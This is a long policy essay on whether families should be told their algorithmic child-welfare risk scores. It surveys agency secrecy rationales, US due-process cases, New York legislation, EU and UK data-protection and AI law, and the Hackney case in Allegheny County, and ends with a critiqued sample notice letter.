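Safety is sometimes a good reason to withhold information. In the 2026 register, the Department of Environmental Protection withheld the name of a cybersecurity vendor because it could help attackers. Someone who knows the product can look for its weaknesses. An agency that withholds facts about a child welfare model should likewise be able to explain how publishing them could lead to a child being injured. For some facts, it could. A violent father who learned that his family's case had just reached the top of the list might threaten the children into silence before the reviewers acted. That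 is a reason to keep one family's ranking secret while an investigation is open, but not to withhold last year's false alarm rate, which would not help him.

Gaming means changing one's behavior to get a better score. Parents can do little to game most of the variables Allegheny published. A mother cannot change her age when her child was born, who paid for the delivery, or how many months she spent in jail last year. She could avoid mental health treatment, which would be terrible, but secrecy doesn't prevent this, because a parent who suspects that treatment counts against her has the same reason to stay away. An agency worried about this would do better to drop the variable, and the ACLU's audit suggests that doing so would reduce accuracy only slightly.

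Callers are a more realistic worry than parents. The old ACS model counted the calls about a child, so a vindictive former partner who knew this could try to raise a family's score by calling repeatedly. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, told The Markup that she blamed an ex-boyfriend and a business partner for two investigations, both of which ended without a finding against her. But people with a grudge already call without reading any documentation, and the model counted those calls as well. The agency could give less weight to unfounded reports, which would protect families whether or not callers knew that the model counted calls.

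Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the model, though it is a strong reason not to publish family records. Allegheny's developers calculated the weights for version 2 from 32,224 records, and no single weight identifies anyone. A table of child deaths by age, race and neighborhood might have counts small enough to point to one family, so the agency should combine groups until no family can be identified. Whether a family may see its own records and score is a separate legal question.

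Trade secrets hardly apply to either of these models. ACS lists no vendor for any of its six tools, and Allegheny paid a university team $500,000 to design its first model. Illinois did have this problem with Rapid Safety Feedback, but it had agreed to a contract that required secrecy, and an agency can refuse such terms. According to Kring-Schreifels, San José, California, makes vendors that use AI fill in a fact sheet on how they obtain and manage data, and its contracts require them to report later changes. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, said vendors had welcomed this. But most of them sell products such as traffic-light systems, and a company that sells only one risk formula might resist. An agency should therefore settle what it may publish before it signs, while the company still wants the sale.

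## What the law entitles families to know

A mother could read everything Allegheny County has published about the AFST and still not know that her children scored 19. Whether she can force the county to disclose the score depends largely on whether the law treats it as part of a decision about her. American courts mainly protect people against decisions that take something away from them. European and British law give the most detailed rights against decisions a computer makes alone. A score that helps a supervisor decide whether to investigate may not be covered by either kind of protection.

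### Three American cases about scores

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state, and therefore a county or city, to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process usually means notice, reasons and a chance to reply. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process a person is owed by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. The leading judgments about scores concern disability benefits, teachers' jobs and prison sentences, not child welfare.

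*K.W. v. Armstrong* began after Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Software set each budget by adding and subtracting dollar amounts, much as a simple risk model adds up weights. For one woman, the calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). Recipients got these figures, but the state's notices did not explain why a budget had fallen.

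The judge ruled that the state must provide written standards for deciding requests for a larger budget, and must give reasons when it rejects one. Assessors also used a copyrighted booklet to score people's abilities, and the state would not allow it as evidence at hearings. The publisher feared that it would lose money and that people would learn how to answer. The judge found that the ban violated due process, because nobody could prove a scoring error without the booklet. A court order limiting who could see the scoring pages would protect the publisher well enough.

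The tool's unreliability counted against the state too. State staff had started with 3,512 records, but the software could use only 733, and officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. A family's lawyer could use this part of the ruling to argue that error rates belong in a due process case. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the parties settled in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair system, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up. When Idaho considered a replacement tool whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading the manual, a magistrate judge rejected that ban as well, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

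In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD*, teachers challenged scores based on their students' test results. The vendor, SAS, kept its method secret even from the school district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, even with far more access to the code.

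The judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to find mistakes. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, and wrote that if an agency cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." The teachers lost their separate argument that the scores measured teaching too badly to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." Education Week (2017) reported that October that the case had settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

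A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when refusing him probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' validity because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it and said it would have been the same without the scores.

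The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to explain the other factors that support the sentence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the requirement that any report containing a score also list the tool's limitations. Loomis had seen his scores and could check the answers he had given, whereas a parent scored by the AFST sees neither the score nor the records behind it.

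### Why an investigation may not count

Parents have a constitutional liberty interest in raising their children, so a county that removes a child owes them notice and a hearing. Federal appeals courts have generally held that an investigation alone does not infringe this interest. In *Kottmyer v. Maas* (2006), for example, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. A court that takes this view does not have to weigh the risk of a mistaken score, because the score has not deprived the parent of anything the Constitution protects.

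If the county later asks a judge to remove the children, its evidence will be what the investigator found, not the score that helped prompt the investigation. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS, told The Markup that nothing her office receives in discovery (the evidence each side must disclose) suggests that ACS used such a tool. ACS can fairly reply that it isn't using the score to prove anything in court. But parents get their strongest procedural rights only after the score has already affected their case.

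Counties usually defend the score by saying it is only one factor. That defense worked in *Loomis*, and a screener can nearly always point to another factor, the call itself. The same defense failed in Houston, where official policy was to get rid of 85 percent of the lowest-rated teachers. The district actually got rid of only 20 to 25 percent of them a year, but the judge still did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score. Allegheny also has an official policy, the default to investigate, and its staff followed it more often than not in the tool's early years. A parent's lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that the score matters, but would still have to show that an investigation takes away something the law protects.

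Other rules protect the mother more directly, although none concerns the score. Federal law requires states that receive child abuse grants to have investigators tell parents about the allegations at first contact. She should therefore learn that someone reported two hungry, unwashed children, though not who reported them. In *In the Interest of Y.W.-B.* (2021), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that a judge needs evidence amounting to probable cause to order a parent to let caseworkers into the home. If she refuses them entry, the county has to give a judge specific facts about her family, which a score of 19 does not supply.

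### State laws and New York's reversal

A legislature could give families a right to their scores without waiting for the courts. New York briefly had a law that would have made information about the models themselves public. It was approved on December 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) covered any software that supports human decisions, at every level of government. It would have required agencies to publish tests of each tool's accuracy and bias, and to stop using a tool if an assessment found discriminatory results.

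Eight weeks later the state repealed these provisions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) removed the whole article on government decisions, so local governments must list only the tools they use for employment decisions. BillTrack50 (2026) dates its enactment to February 13, 2026. The article was not due to take effect until December 2026, so ACS never had to comply with it. Anyone who finds the 2025 text online could mistake it for current law. The article would have done little for individual families anyway, because it required agencies to describe their procedure for notifying people, "if any," but not to have one.

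The proposed Digital Fairness Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4276* (2025), goes much further. It would require an agency to tell people in plain language that it had used an automated system, how the system reached its result, which variables it considered, and whether staff departed from its recommendation. People could ask for a human review and then go to court. The bill expressly covers systems that only aid human decisions. Agencies would also have to archive old versions of these systems so that people could challenge decisions made under them, which would help a family whose case began before a model was retrained.

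However, the rules on notice and review apply only to systems that help determine an individual's "rights, benefits, opportunities, or services," and that list does not clearly include investigations. ACS says its extra reviews can lead to referrals for services, so families could argue that the rules apply. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the word "investigations."

The bill has not become law. LegiList's *S 4276* (2025) dates its last action to January 7, 2026, when it was in committee, and LegiScan's *New York Legislature* page lists the 2025–2026 session as adjourned for good, so supporters will have to reintroduce it. The city's disclosure laws, Local Law 35 and the GUARD Act, concern tools in general and do not entitle a family to its own score.

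Other states offer families little more. Connecticut requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for discrimination, but it gives parents no right to an explanation of their case. Colorado's 2024 AI law covers decisions to provide or deny essential government services, and a child welfare investigation does not clearly fit that description. The legislature has also postponed and reconsidered the law, so a lawyer in Douglas or Larimer County would need to check which provisions, if any, are in force.

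Idaho has a stricter law, but it applies to criminal defendants. Since 2019, a defendant there has been entitled to review the data and calculations behind a pretrial risk score, and the tool's maker cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Idaho also uses a predictive model at its central child welfare intake, but the law does not give parents that right. The difference is hard to justify on technical grounds, since the state has already decided that risk scores can be explained and checked.

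### Access to a score in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organization holds about them, whether or not they have suffered any loss. A risk score linked to a named family is personal data, so a parent can ask for it without first proving that it caused the investigation.

The score may legally be the child's data, so a parent may have to request it on the child's behalf. National law may also restrict access to protect an investigation or another person, such as a child who has described abuse. These restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, so an agency should be able to explain why disclosing a particular score would cause harm.

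A right to reasons is harder to establish. Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved" for article 22 decisions, those based solely on automated processing and with legal or similarly significant effects. A child protection agency would argue that its decision to investigate was not solely automated because a supervisor approved it.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organization that produces a score to disclaim decisions based on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer would get no reasons from either company, because the bank could not explain the score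 and the agency could say it had not made the decision.

A family could argue that a screening score works the same way, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, whereas Allegheny's staff overrode the automatic screen-in fairly often. A child protection agency that calculates its own scores also cannot claim ignorance of them, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. New York's model selects families for review more or less automatically, but under the European test a court would have to decide whether a second look at an investigation already under way significantly affects a family.

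The best precedent for families is a 2020 Dutch judgment in which the District Court of The Hague struck down the rules for SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for fraud investigation. A flag had no direct legal consequences, and officials still had to investigate. But the court found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life, and that people could not check how the system had reached it. The judgment binds no other country, and it rested on the right to private life rather than on the GDPR alone. Families elsewhere can still cite it against the claim that a score is harmless because it only starts an investigation.

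If article 22 does apply, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) describes the explanation an organization must give. An Austrian company refused a woman a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had produced the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. In the invented Pittsburgh calculation, the agency could meet this standard by telling the mother that her baby would have scored 16 instead of 18 without the behavioral health record.

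The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording article 22, so a lawyer should check the current text before relying on it.

### Whether the AI Act covers child protection

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act looks more promising for families because it does not require a decision to be fully automated. It applies when an authority's decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 separately requires authorities to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about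 them.

These duties depend on a list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the act, which does not name child protection screening. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. A model like the one planned in Gladsaxe, which was meant to find families to offer help, might fit if it determined who received a service. A model used to decide whether to investigate a parent fits poorly. The entry on predicting who will become a victim of crime applies to law enforcement, which normally does not include social services departments.

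If a use falls within Annex III, the agency cannot avoid high-risk classification by calling the score preparatory, because the act treats systems that profile people as high-risk even when they only prepare a decision. The agency might instead argue that its model is not AI, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some uses of linear or logistic regression fall outside the definition. A family could then have fewer rights when the agency uses a simple model than when it uses an opaque one, even if the score affects them in the same way.

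The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 86 depends on those rules, so families probably can't use it before then. Public authorities with systems already in use may have until August 2030 to comply. An agency writing documentation now should not cite article 86 as a protection that families already have.

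### Britain's new rules and the argument over prediction

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 5, 2026. Organizations may now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, although restrictions remain when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

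These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement." That wording helps a parent somewhat, because a supervisor who approves every high score without thinking might not count as meaningful involvement. The act also requires organizations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. But if a supervisor read the nurse's account and weighed it with the score, the new articles probably give the parent no right to an explanation.

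A parent could ask for the score as personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows a council to refuse when a parent requests a child's "child abuse data" and disclosure would not be in the child's best interests. The definition includes information about whether a child may be at risk of abuse, which describes a risk score fairly exactly. There is good reason for the exemption, since an abusive parent might punish a child for what the file contains. But a council that used it to refuse every request would be ignoring the best-interests condition.

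Other British law is more useful to parents. Under the Children Act 1989, a council in England must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. A parent can ask the High Court to review whether the council had such cause, and in 2013 the court ruled that Haringey, a London borough, had acted unlawfully in opening an enquiry after an anonymous report. If a council opened an enquiry mainly because of a risk score, it would have to defend the score in such a review.

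Councils must also consider whether their tools discriminate. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not properly checked its facial recognition software for racial and sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but that did not excuse the force. The same equality duty applies to a council that buys a risk model.

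The government has been encouraging councils to use AI in children's social care. In July 2026 the family law barrister Baljinder Bath examined that policy in *Predictive AI in children's social care* and proposed a pause. 4PB's *Predictive AI in children's social care* (2026), a notice from Bath's chambers, says the technology could do good but could also harm marginalized groups if councils use it carelessly. *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* traces councils' interest in these tools to staff cuts, financial pressure and reviews of child deaths in which services had missed the danger.

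Campaigners doubt that the models work well enough to be worth the risk. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions* cites a 2020 study by What Works for Children's Services in which the best model missed four out of five children at risk. The campaign adds that the model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help. Taken literally, this means it flagged safe children three times as often as endangered ones. The figure more likely means that three out of five flags were wrong, which is a different but still serious problem. The original report is therefore a safer source for a councillor quoting the study.

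### The same mother in three places

Suppose the mother of the two hungry siblings lives in Pittsburgh, an EU city or an English city. In each place, her children score 19, and a supervisor reads the nurse's report, sees that the score is high and approves an investigation.

| | Pittsburgh | EU city | English city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she learn the score? | No clear right | Probably, unless national law restricts access | Possibly, unless disclosure would be against the children's interests |
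| Can she get reasons for it? | No, only the allegations | Only if a court finds that staff relied on it strongly | Only if the supervisor's involvement was not meaningful |
| Can she contest it? | Not directly, though she can contest a removal | She can have wrong data corrected, and might challenge the score under article 22 | She can have wrong data corrected and ask a court to review the enquiry |

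In both European cases, much depends on what the supervisor did. An approval on a form proves little. Records of how often supervisors disagree with high scores, how long they spend on each report and what reasons they write down would be much better evidence. Without these records, both the agency and the parent will struggle to prove whether the human decisions were more than a formality.

A mother's lawyer in the EU or England should request the underlying records along with the score, because her right to correct a wrong record does not depend on who made the decision. If her file includes another woman's drug treatment, she can have it removed without having to win an argument about automation. In Pittsburgh, the lawyer's best opportunity may come only if the county takes the case to court, where a judge can at least ask for the score, as one judge there has done.

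## Telling families about their score

An agency may tell a family its score even where no law requires it to. In April 2022, Larimer County, Colorado, planned to do so if it kept the tool it was testing, which resembled the AFST. Thad Paul, a manager in the county's children's services, told the Associated Press that his office wanted to reduce the power imbalance between agency and family, and thought it "unethical not to share the score with families."

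### Which agencies disclose scores

| Agency | Who gets the score | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Call screening staff, but not investigators or families | April 2024 |
| Oregon | Hotline staff, but not families | April 2022, shortly before it dropped the model |
| New York's ACS | Not families, their lawyers or caseworkers | 2025 |
| Larimer County | Caseworkers, with a plan to tell families | April 2022 |

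Larimer evidently went ahead with its tool, since Safe and Stable Futures lists it among the Colorado counties that have put models into use. It is much less clear whether the county also began telling families their scores. Late in 2023, Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer who investigates these tools, said in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that the ACLU knew of no agency that told parents under investigation, or their lawyers, what their score was. Either Larimer had not started by then, or it had started without the ACLU hearing about it. Larimer can therefore be cited only as a county that planned to share scores.

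Allegheny's practice seems unchanged. Officials said in 2017 that they kept the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, and in 2023 they still would not give it to parents. In its April 2024 summary, the county again limited the score to call screening. A lawyer should ask whether that limit still applies.

Keeping the score from investigators makes sense, but it complicates telling parents the score. If the mother of the two hungry siblings gets a letter giving the score as 19, she may well show it to the investigator and ask what it means, revealing the number the county wanted to hide. An agency could list the records that affected the score and leave out the number, although an investigator who saw the list might guess that the score was high. It could also give the number only to the mother's lawyer, if she has one.

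Most families in New York don't know there is a score to ask for. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes interviews with 13 Black parents whom ACS had investigated, only two of whom knew that the agency used algorithms. The paper later reports that parents "felt" the model's judgment in their dealings with caseworkers, but some of them may have connected their treatment with a model only after a researcher told them that one existed.

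### The Hackney family

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed score concerns Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple in the Pittsburgh area. In October 2021 they took their seven-month-old daughter to a pediatrician because she was refusing her bottle, and then to a hospital, where doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) recounts what followed, relying mainly on the couple's lawsuit. On November 10, someone told the state's hotline that the parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A caseworker began investigating on November 15, and the county took the baby into foster care three days later.

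Robin Frank, who later represented the couple, told the ABA Journal that they had asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back. The caseworker reportedly answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." This account is secondhand and hard to reconcile with the county's rule that caseworkers never see the score. The caseworker may have been guessing or meant some other assessment. The county could have cleared this up by telling the parents whether the AFST had scored them and what the result was, but the Associated Press reported that officials would not disclose it.

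The Hackneys suspected that their disabilities had counted against them, but they had no way to find out. The county has acknowledged using data tied to disabilities, and said it had sometimes removed such data when it updated the model. Whether the Hackneys were right depends on which version scored them, if any did. Version 2, still in use in July 2021, counted only the use of behavioral health services, while version 3, in use by 2023, also counted diagnoses. According to the lawsuit, Andrew Hackney has borderline intellectual functioning and a cognitive disorder from a stroke, while Lauren Hackney has a mild intellectual disability and anxiety. Of these, the anxiety seems the most likely to have left a behavioral health record.

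A full explanation of the score might still have changed little. A report about an underfed baby in medical care would probably have led to an investigation whatever the score was. The mistake the parents allege happened during that investigation, after the score was calculated, so it couldn't have affected the score. They say the household fed the baby six to nine times a day, but the caseworker wrote down two to three. To dispute that, they needed the caseworker's notes. But they could have learned from an explanation whether a disability had raised the score, which was the question behind their complaint to the federal government.

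Several people filed such complaints in the fall of 2022. Frank filed one for the Hackneys and filed or assisted with two others, which concerned mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. In January 2023, the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported, citing three anonymous sources, that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into the AFST. The county said it had not heard from the lawyers. Frank later said that a formal investigation began that February, but the Justice Department declined to comment.

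No outcome has become public. The Justice Department does publish some findings of this kind. In 2024, it found that Arizona's child safety agency discriminated against parents with disabilities, and wrote that concerns about one mother rested on "stereotypes and speculation, not specific things the mother did." Its silence about Allegheny could mean that it found nothing, dropped the matter or never finished. So neither a lawyer nor the county can cite the inquiry as evidence about whether the AFST discriminates.

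The underlying disagreement is about whether disability should count at all. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on child welfare and disability, objects that disability data measure something people can't change rather than their behavior. The county replies that the data help predict removal and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Emily Putnam-Hornstein adds that she knows of no risk assessment in the field, on paper or on a computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. Her point is a fair answer to anyone who would go back to checklists, but it doesn't settle whether a diagnosis should count against a parent who looks after the child well. A case explanation wouldn't settle that either.

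The Hackneys sued the county in February 2024 for disability discrimination. Press accounts of the suit describe the conduct of caseworkers and supervisors but do not mention the AFST. This is unsurprising, since the Hackneys' lawyers had never seen the score and could do little with it. When the Hackneys sued, a judge had already allowed the county to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents, and the court had scheduled a custody hearing for May. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reported that the foster parents had already adopted her, which conflicts with that schedule.

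### How reasons could help a family

No agency is known to give families the reasons for their scores, so nobody has measured the effects of doing so. The evidence about benefits comes from related situations, and much of the case for them relies on argument instead of evidence.

Mistakes in the records are well documented. Oregon DHS wrote that its own administrative data "likely contain inaccuracies as well as bias," and Allegheny ran the AFST with faulty inputs for more than two years. It is a reasonable guess that parents would catch such mistakes. A mother, unlike a screener, knows whether she ever went to a particular clinic. But she can check only the entries about herself, and she is unlikely to notice that software has miscalculated a percentage.

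Finding a mistake also doesn't help a family if nobody will fix it. The 2023 audit of the AFST found no mechanism for amending past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organizations that carried it out. Some accurate records cause a similar problem. A father who was once in jail can't have that removed as an error, and the auditors wrote that people with such records are "forever seen as riskier to their children," as HRDAG quotes them. An explanation would tell him why his score is high but wouldn't give him a way to change it.

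Lawyers argue that knowing the reasons for a score would help them defend parents. Frank told the Associated Press that families should have a right to everything in their file. A list of the records behind a score could at least show her which files to request. But the county's lawyer could also bring up a high score in court, where a judge might give it too much weight. An agency that discloses scores should therefore commit in writing not to use them as evidence against parents.

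Giving reasons for a score might also lead to help for the family. If a family's file shows repeated reports about a lack of food, an agency could offer groceries before it sends an investigator. This is the weakest of the claimed benefits, because most of what raises a score, such as four earlier reports, isn't a need that a service could meet. The county defends its use of disability data by saying that parents with disabilities may need support, but it keeps the score from the workers who could arrange that support. The Hackneys' lawyer said that the couple received no services until five months after the removal. An agency can also help without giving reasons, as ACS does when it uses a model to choose candidates for housing vouchers.

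### How reasons could hurt a family

A high score can feel like a verdict. Allegheny officials recognized this early. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) includes a question on how the county limits the risk of stigma. There is a little direct evidence of the effect. One mother in Washington's study, called Kassy in the essay, learned about the algorithms during her interview and said of ACS that "they know how to make a human feel inhumane." Participants in Brown and colleagues' workshops also heard a stated chance of removal as a threat. An agency should expect distress and have someone available to talk to parents when the letter arrives, though it would be odd to conclude that Kassy was better off not knowing.

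Telling every family its score would alert many parents to reports that the agency never investigated. In the Colorado county that *Better Together* studied, teams screened out about 70 percent of reports, and those families often never learned that anyone had reported them. If the county had sent a letter for every report during the trial, about 2,000 of the 2,832 letters would have been about reports it was not going to investigate. Some parents would be frightened, and some would try to find out who called. But screened-out families also have a reason to be told, because a wrong record in their file will count again the next time someone calls. A sensible compromise would be to notify the families whom the agency investigates and answer the others if they ask.

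The letter could also reveal one family member's records to another. AFST scores draw on the records of other people named in the report. If a mother reads that "a household member's" addiction treatment raised the score, and her father is the only other adult in the home, she will know the treatment was his. Leaving the item out protects him, but nobody in the family can then check whether the record is right. The best solution is probably to show each adult their own records separately.

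Dates can be dangerous too. Kassy went to a police station to report that her child's father had assaulted her, and the officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. If the father had later read a list of reports by date and source, he could have worked out that she had gone to the police. Nobody has documented a case in which an explanation of a score caused this kind of harm, but the risk is clear enough that an agency should remove callers' details and ask a parent privately where to send the letter.

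Parents who learn that treatment raises a score may avoid treatment. There is good evidence for part of this worry. According to Washington, one of ACS's models for families in prevention services uses at least 70 items from an assessment that covers mental health and coping, and at least 21 about enrollment in therapy programs. One parent came to the agency's attention because her therapist reported her. Parents therefore have reason to be wary of treatment whether or not anyone explains their scores. No study has shown that an explanation would lead more of them to avoid it.

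A low score could falsely reassure a parent. A mother who learns that her children scored 9 may think the agency has cleared her, although a supervisor can still order an investigation and one new record can change the score. An accurate explanation can also make a bad decision seem sound. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, written explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. The same might happen in child welfare, where a parent could give up a good objection because the letter seems thorough, but this is a guess.

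The work of checking falls on people who are already under pressure, and this harm is better documented than most of the others. Kassy signed a form releasing her son's medical records without reading it closely because, she said, "I just wanted them out of my face." Another mother said ACS stopped her visits with her children after she refused to sign. Parents in the study often answered caseworkers' questions without knowing they could decline or call a lawyer. If an agency sends such parents a page of factors and a deadline, many will miss the deadline, and the agency may treat their silence as agreement. Others will reveal too much in their replies. A mother who writes that the drug treatment was her sister's may have told the investigator something new about who lives in the house.

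Parents with intellectual disabilities would find this hardest, and they have particular reason to ask what counted toward their score. The Hackneys got lawyers only after the county had taken their daughter and gone to court. Offering advice with the first letter would cost more, but it would reach parents while they could still use it.

### What a duty to explain would do to the agency

There is no example so far of a duty to give reasons pushing an agency toward a simpler model, as supporters of explanation hope it would. Developers who chose readable models did so for practical reasons. A duty to explain might have more effect on which records agencies use. The tool in *Better Together* used child welfare records that caseworkers could already open, and Grimon and Mills think it helped that staff clearly understood what went into it. A county can also correct its own files, but if the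 AFST counts a wrong jail or Medicaid record, the human services department may have to send the mother to another office, which may not answer before the investigation ends.

Explanations would also take time. Allegheny makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Spending ten minutes checking a letter for each one would take over 13 hours a day, or nearly two full-time jobs. A large county could afford that, but a small one would find it harder. The letters needn't delay screening, because staff can finish them after they decide. Requiring staff to finish the letter first would be a mistake when a child may be in danger.

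A greater worry is that the letters would become a formality. Staff with 80 to send will be tempted to write "your family's history with our department" in all of them, and managers may prefer wording that can't get them into trouble. An auditor could test for this by covering the names on 20 letters and asking someone with the case files to match each letter to its family. If that person can't match them, the letters don't give the reasons for each family's score.

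### A sample notice

Allegheny has already written for parents about another model. In its answers to common questions about Hello Baby, the voluntary program for newborns, Allegheny County DHS (2020) takes up whether families can opt out of the model, whether staff can use its results in an investigation, and whether refusing the program can lead to a report. A notice about a screening score should deal with equally blunt questions. Here is an invented one for the mother in Pittsburgh:

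A letter telling a parent about her children's scores could read: "Dear Ms. Carter, On March 2, someone told us that your children were often hungry and unwashed. A supervisor read the report and decided that we should visit you. The supervisor also saw that a computer program had marked the report as high-risk. The program uses county records to give each child a score from 1 to 20. Your nine-year-old scored 19 and your five-year-old scored 16. A high score means that courts more often placed children with similar records in foster care. It is not a percentage, and it does not mean that you hurt your children. Two things raised the score of 19 the most. The first was four reports about your family in the past year. Without them, the score would be 15. The second was a record that you had drug treatment in 2023. Without it, the score would be 17. Records about other adults also counted, but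 we cannot show you those. If a record about you is wrong, you can call 555-0142 until March 20. We will answer within ten working days and calculate the score again. For free legal advice, you can call 555-0177."

The notice shows clearly which factors mattered. Ms. Carter can see at once that the drug treatment isn't hers and what difference it made to her score. But the county leaves out that 18 is the threshold for the high-risk label, so she can't tell that investigation would not have been the default without the wrong record.

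The letter is less clear about what information the program used. "County records" could mean almost anything, and she wouldn't see a mistake that moved the score by less than the two listed items. The county should attach every record about her that the program counted. It should also hand her the letter in private, since a partner who opened it would read about drug treatment.

The county offers to correct only wrong records. The records of the four reports may be accurate even if a vindictive neighbor made every report, and the letter gives her no way to say so. The county also promises to recalculate the score but not to reconsider the visit, so she could win the correction without any effect on the visit.

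The deadlines are the worst part. In the Hackney case, the removal took place three days after the caseworker's first visit, so an answer within ten working days would have come too late. A March 20 deadline also makes no sense for a wrong record, because the program will count that record again the next time someone calls.

As for help, Ms. Carter gets two telephone numbers. She doesn't learn who will answer the first one, whether that person can open her file, or whether the investigator will hear what she says. If she reads poorly or speaks little English, she may not get as far as the numbers. The county could replace the last paragraph with this:

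> We usually visit when a family's score is 18 or more. If a record about you is wrong, you can ask us to correct it at any time. You can call 555-0142 to reach a records worker who is not part of the investigation and can read this letter to you in your language. If the correction brings the score below 18, a supervisor will decide by the end of the next working day whether the investigation should continue. What you tell us may go into your file, so you may want to speak to a lawyer first. You can speak to one today for free at 555-0177.
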